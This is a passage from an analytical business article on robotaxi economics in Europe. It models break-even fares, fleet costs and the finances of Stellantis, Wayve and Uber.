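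The Zagreb service also shows how much of the technology Europe imports. The software and the car are Chinese, the onboard computer uses Nvidia chips, and the booking app is partly American. Europe's contribution is Verne's local operation. In London, by contrast, the software is British, though the car is a Ford.

### Does it matter if Europe is late?

A late start may do passengers little harm. A robotaxi company that already works well in one country can open in new cities quickly, as Waymo did in September. European cities can also learn from others' early mistakes. Members of the London Assembly Transport Committee heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. A city that waits until companies have fixed such problems gets a better service, but also waits longer for any reduction in crashes.

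A head start of a few months in one city seems to be worth little to a company by itself. If Wayve got permission for 100 driverless cars in London and had the market to itself for a year, it would complete 730,000 trips at 20 trips per car each day. Waymo's American fleet completes that many in about ten days. Wayve would learn a lot about London but would not catch up with Waymo's general experience, and Waymo could still open its app to Londoners a year later.

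Passengers are not very loyal, either. Uber and Lyft had operated in San Francisco for more than a decade before robotaxis became common there, yet Waymo now has around a quarter of the city's ride-hailing trips, according to estimates cited by TaxiPoint. Waymo won that share with a product that felt different. A second driverless company in London would find it harder to win passengers, because its cars would feel much like the first company's.

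The argument against waiting is that a company can learn some skills only by running cars without a driver, such as how to deal with a car that stops in a junction, a passenger who falls asleep, or a police officer who wants the car moved. Waymo and Pony.ai have years of practice at this. While Wayve runs only supervised cars, it gathers driving data but gains very little of this experience, so it may fall further behind the leaders even as its software improves.

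City rules could also favor companies that enter early. If TfL agrees to a limited number of driverless cars in total, the first companies in could fill most of the quota. Zagreb's proposal has no such limit, so Verne's early start there would protect it less from later rivals.

Stellantis probably has more to lose from a long delay than Wayve. Wayve can put its software in a Ford, a Nissan or whatever car is ready. Stellantis can earn money from robotaxis only if operators choose its vehicles, and other manufacturers are already supplying them. Pony.ai uses the Arcfox, and Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai van, comes from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Once an operator has approvals, spare parts and trained mechanics for one model, a competing van has to be clearly better or cheaper to justify switching.

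## Could a robotaxi shared by three companies make money?

A shared robotaxi could make money, but only if it runs without a safety driver and stays busy. In a simple model with invented but plausible inputs, a driverless car breaks even at a fare of about €1.43 per kilometre, almost exactly what Uber charged on a set of Los Angeles airport routes. With a safety driver, the break-even fare rises to about €4.40. Even if each car covers its own costs, Wayve and Stellantis would need thousands of them before robotaxis made much difference to their accounts.

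### One company or three

Tesla develops the software, builds the car, runs the fleet and owns the app. Stellantis, Wayve and Uber plan to divide these jobs.

| | One company | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | Keeps all of it | Divide it between them |
| Software | Taxi income has to cover most of the development cost | The developer also sells to other customers, including makers of private cars |
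| Vehicles | Buys or builds its own | The carmaker can sell the same van to several operators |
| Passengers | Has to attract them to a new app | Start with Uber's existing customers |
| Changes | One management decides | Every company affected has to agree |

Waymo falls between the two. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* says that Waymo has its own app, hires Moove to charge and maintain cars, and offers rides through Uber in some cities. In Austin, its cars provided about 20% of Uber's rides. Sacra estimates that full control lowers Tesla's cost to about $0.81 a mile, compared with $1.40 for Waymo, but slows its rollout. Tesla's simpler sensors probably explain part of that gap, so it isn't a precise measure of what a company saves by owning everything.

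### A break-even model

Let c be the cost of driving the car one kilometre, u the share of its kilometres with a paying passenger, and s the share of the fare that goes to the software and platform companies. For each kilometre driven, the fleet owner receives u(1 − s) times the fare. The owner breaks even when that equals c, so:

break-even fare = c ÷ (u(1 − s))

Suppose the car costs €0.60 per kilometre, carries a passenger for 60% of its distance, and Wayve and Uber together take 30%:

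€0.60 ÷ (0.6 × 0.7) ≈ €1.43 per kilometre

The next table changes one input at a time and then all three together.

| Inputs | Break-even fare per km |
|---|---|
| c = €0.60, u = 0.6, s = 0.3 | €1.43 |
| Cost falls to €0.40 | €0.95 |
| Cost rises to €0.80 | €1.90 |
| Passengers on board for 70% of the distance | €1.22 |
| Passengers on board for 50% of the distance | €1.71 |
| Wayve and Uber take 20% | €1.25 |
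| Wayve and Uber take 40% | €1.67 |
| All three favourable | €0.71 |
| All three unfavourable | €2.67 |

A safety driver matters more than any of these. If the driver costs €25 an hour and the car averages 20 kilometres an hour, that adds €1.25 per kilometre, which raises c to €1.85 and the break-even fare to €4.40. Live in the Future, a website that publishes rough cost estimates, puts a human monitor in a Tesla at only $0.46 a mile because it spreads one $40,000 salary over 87,600 miles. At 15 miles an hour, that is nearly 6,000 hours of driving, or three people's work. Uber charges its normal fares for Wayve's supervised rides in London, so it is almost certainly losing money on them.

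### What the real inputs might be

The best available figures for c are outsiders' estimates for American cars. Live in the Future lists yearly costs for a car that drives 120 miles a day. Dividing their total by the distance gives $1.49 a mile for Waymo's older Jaguar, $1.04 for its new Ojai van and $0.62 for a Tesla Model Y. At $1.16 to the euro, these are about €0.80, €0.56 and €0.33 per kilometre. The €0.60 in the example is therefore reasonable for a van with a full set of sensors, though the list leaves out interest on the money used to buy the car.

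The same website's other table lists the Ojai at $0.64 a mile. Most of the difference probably comes from mileage, because that table seems to be based on 240 miles a day. Depreciation and insurance cost nearly the same however far a car drives, so doubling the mileage nearly halves their cost per mile.

Uber's trip figures support the distance behind the lower cost estimate. On the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said the number of trips a self-driving car on the app makes each day is often between the mid-20s and the low 30s. If a car makes 28 trips of 8 kilometres, it drives 224 kilometres with passengers and, when u is 0.6, about 373 in total, or 232 miles. At that rate, the van would cover about 340,000 miles in four years, so the low cost depends on Stellantis building one that lasts that long.

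There is no good public figure for u. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* says Waymo has to raise utilisation from about 35% to 55% to become fully profitable. Sacra lists empty miles separately, so by "utilisation" it probably means the share of time a car is in use, and its percentages shouldn't be used for u in the formula.

The companies haven't published s either. Part of it covers software and an app, which a company that does everything itself would also have to pay for. Suppose those cost €1 billion a year. Waymo's 500,000 trips a week, at 8 kilometres each, come to about 208 million paid kilometres a year, so the cost would be €4.80 per kilometre. Thirty percent of a fare of €1.43 per kilometre is €0.43. The single company would need about 11 times Waymo's volume to match that. Paying a share of each fare is therefore cheaper until a fleet becomes very large, when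 owning the software costs less.

### Are present fares high enough?

*Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), a paper about air taxis, found average Uber fares of $1.92 to $3.90 a mile on six routes to and from Los Angeles airport. Together the six trips cost $381 for 144 miles, or $2.65 a mile. This is €1.42 per kilometre, a cent below the example's break-even fare.

The match is a coincidence, and Los Angeles is a poor guide to London or Hamburg. Airport trips are long, which usually lowers the price per mile, and part of the fare may go to taxes and airport charges. Still, the comparison suggests that a driverless car must beat the example on at least one input to make money at today's prices.

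Those prices could also change. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, gives average prices in the San Francisco Bay Area of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. Waymo's average was about 13% higher than Uber's, a smaller premium than in mid-2025. Tesla's low price is a limited threat for now, because it had only about 160 cars in the area, with employees on board, and customers waited 15 minutes on average. If Tesla could offer that price with thousands of driverless cars, an operator with a break-even fare like the one in the example would have serious trouble competing.

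### Who would own and look after the cars?

Uber owns and operates the London cars. The June memorandum leaves vehicle purchases to a later contract, so the middle column below is a guess based on Uber's existing arrangements. The costs are Live in the Future's estimates for one Ojai driving 120 miles a day.

| Job | Likely company | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the car | Uber or an outside investor | $25,000 in lost value |
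| Insurance | Bought by the owner | $8,000 |
| Cleaning and daily operations | Uber's fleet contractor | $5,000 |
| Maintenance | Contractor, with parts from Stellantis | $4,000 |
| Remote assistance | Wayve or Uber | $1,867 |
| Charging | Fleet contractor | $1,825 |

In Tokyo, the contractor is to be Hinomaru Kotsu.

Owning the vehicles is by far the largest cost. Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* reports that in late 2025 Uber's finance chief said the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish how fleets perform financially. By August 2026, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), the company was evaluating ways for outside investors to finance part of the fleets. Those investors will want records of how many trips a car makes and what it is worth after a few years. Stellantis vans running Wayve's software have no such records, so Uber would probably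 have to buy the first ones itself.

Remote assistance costs more per car in a small fleet than in a large one. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Human Progress. Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 cars in early 2025. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, so a fleet of 15 cars would need one employee for every three cars, which would eliminate most of the savings from removing the driver.

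### Why Uber has so many partners

Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving vehicles over the coming years, by investing in other companies and infrastructure and by promising to buy cars. Its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network. In August, Uber's app offered self-driving cars in seven cities, and the company was aiming for as many as 15 by the end of the year. Khosrowshahi expects cars using Nvidia's technology in 28 cities by 2028, and cars from the electric-car maker Rivian in perhaps two cities that year.

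The 120,000-vehicle fleet is a long way off. Khosrowshahi expected only about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the app by the end of 2026, about 0.6% of the promised fleet, and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). If the cars cost $100,000 each, all 120,000 would cost $12 billion. That is more than the minimum Uber plans to commit in total, which helps explain its interest in outside investors.

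Khosrowshahi says Uber has signed so many developers because nobody knows which will do best in which place. He compares them to AI models, where several good ones appeared instead of a single winner, and says Uber doesn't want to be "dependent on one partner". The comparison makes changing partners look easier than it is, because replacing a city's fleet is far harder than switching an app from one language model to another. Still, having several partners helps Uber, because if Wayve is late in London, Uber can offer Baidu's cars there instead.

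A developer with a good enough car could stop needing Uber. Waymo already has its own app in most of its cities. On the August call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about press reports on Uber's relationship with Waymo. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" and said Uber believed the service in Austin and Atlanta would continue next year, but he did not guarantee it.

Uber's better answer is that human drivers can cover peaks in demand. Suppose a district needs 100 cars in the afternoon and 300 on a Friday night. A company with only robotaxis must own 300 and leave many of them idle for most of the week, or own fewer and make people wait. On Uber, 100 robotaxis could stay busy all day while human drivers cover the rest. Sacra notes that a human driver can log off at 2 p.m., but Waymo still has to pay for its cars. Uber calls this combination of people and software a "hybrid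 future", and expects developers to run their own apps while also making cars available on Uber.

Uber also says its market share rose over the past year in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, which all have many robotaxis. This is moderate evidence that Waymo isn't pushing Uber out. It would be stronger if Uber had given the percentages in its remarks, since Uber could be gaining customers from Lyft while losing them to Waymo. Robotaxis also still make relatively few trips. Khosrowshahi put the total at hundreds of thousands a week, compared with 300 million for Uber, including deliveries. Uber's position will be much harder to defend if a rival can offer short waits at any hour without human drivers.

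Wayve is a safer partner for Uber in this respect because it has no ride-hailing app. Wayve's own risk is that Uber could replace it with another developer and keep the passengers.

### What Stellantis can afford

Stellantis lost €22.3 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *Stellantis (STLAM) Q3 2025 TU earnings summary*, largely because of charges for changing its electric-car strategy. It has recovered somewhat since. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 1% to €37.6 billion, and it made a net profit of €217 million over nine months, according to ABC Bourse's *Stellantis réduit ses pertes de 90 % au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026). But it lost €453 million in the third quarter, according to alVolante's *Stellantis* (2026). Europe was the only region where it had a negative margin, despite a 65% rise in electric sales, according to Bouchaala's *Chez Stellantis, l'Europe est la seule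 région dans le rouge* (2026).

Cash is the tighter limit for Stellantis. Phillips (2026) reports in *Stellantis Jumps 9% as Q3 Income Rises and It Holds Its Outlook* that the industrial business was still using more cash than it generated and that management aims to reverse this in 2027. Stellantis suspended its 2026 dividend, and its credit rating was one step above junk. After its shares fell 58% during the year, the company, which ships about 1.3 million vehicles a quarter, had a market value of about $12 billion. That was not much more than Uber plans to commit to self-driving vehicles and only 1.4 times Wayve's $8.6 billion valuation.

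Stellantis is cutting costs and hopes to save €6 billion a year by 2028. It can probably afford to adapt a van it already makes, but owning thousands of taxis would tie up cash it can't spare, so selling them to Uber would suit it much better. It also owns a leasing company, Leasys, which could rent vans to fleets, but then Stellantis or its lenders would have to finance them.

The first orders would add little to Stellantis's revenue. If it sold 5,000 vans at a hypothetical €60,000 each, it would take in €300 million, or 0.8% of one quarter's revenue. Development costs could easily exceed the profit. If the backup systems and sensor fittings cost €300 million to engineer, that would be €60,000 per van over 5,000 vans, which is the entire price, but only €6,000 per van over 50,000. Having several robotaxi partners helps Stellantis because it could spread these costs over more vans.

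Durability could give Stellantis an advantage, because it already makes vans for businesses that use them heavily. A van that lasted five years instead of four would cut the largest cost in the table by a fifth, not counting the cost of any extra repairs.

### Doubts about the profits

The pessimists' best evidence is how much Waymo has spent. Live in the Future estimates that Alphabet has invested over $30 billion in Waymo and projects that Waymo's 2026 revenue will be $700 million to $800 million. It also predicts that cheaper fleets from Zoox, Pony.ai and Baidu will keep fares below what Waymo needs.

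Sacra estimates that Waymo has a contribution margin of about 63% in San Francisco and is nearing profitability there. Contribution margin is the share of revenue left after the costs that rise with each ride, so it normally excludes software development. If Waymo earned 63% on $750 million of annual revenue, it would have about $470 million a year for everything else, and recovering $30 billion would take over 60 years. Waymo is growing quickly, so its revenue won't stay at that level, and money already spent shouldn't decide whether it opens in another city. But the calculation shows why a newcomer would rather license software than develop it.

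It Can Think's *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* is even more optimistic, predicting about $75,000 of profit in the first year from each of Waymo's cheaper new vehicles. That figure seems to count the lower purchase price as income, but Waymo saves that money once per car, not every year.

Uber responds to doubters that its customers keep cars busy. If that is right, the 28-trip car in the example would take about €117,000 a year in fares. If the 30% were split into 20% for Uber and 10% for Wayve, Uber would receive about €23,400 and Wayve €11,700, and the owner would spend the remaining €81,800 on running the car. Wayve's share would be far more than the hypothetical $500 it might earn once from a private car. But Wayve would need about 6,000 such robotaxis to cover its earlier-mentioned £62 million loss, around three times Uber's 2027 target for all its partners combined.

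Uber can afford to wait for fleets of that size. It generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to June 2026, although it is also buying the delivery company Delivery Hero and its own shares. Investors are less sure about its core ride-hailing business. In *Uber Earnings* (2026), Szumski of Morningstar saw unresolved concerns about it in November, after a quarter of strong growth in deliveries.
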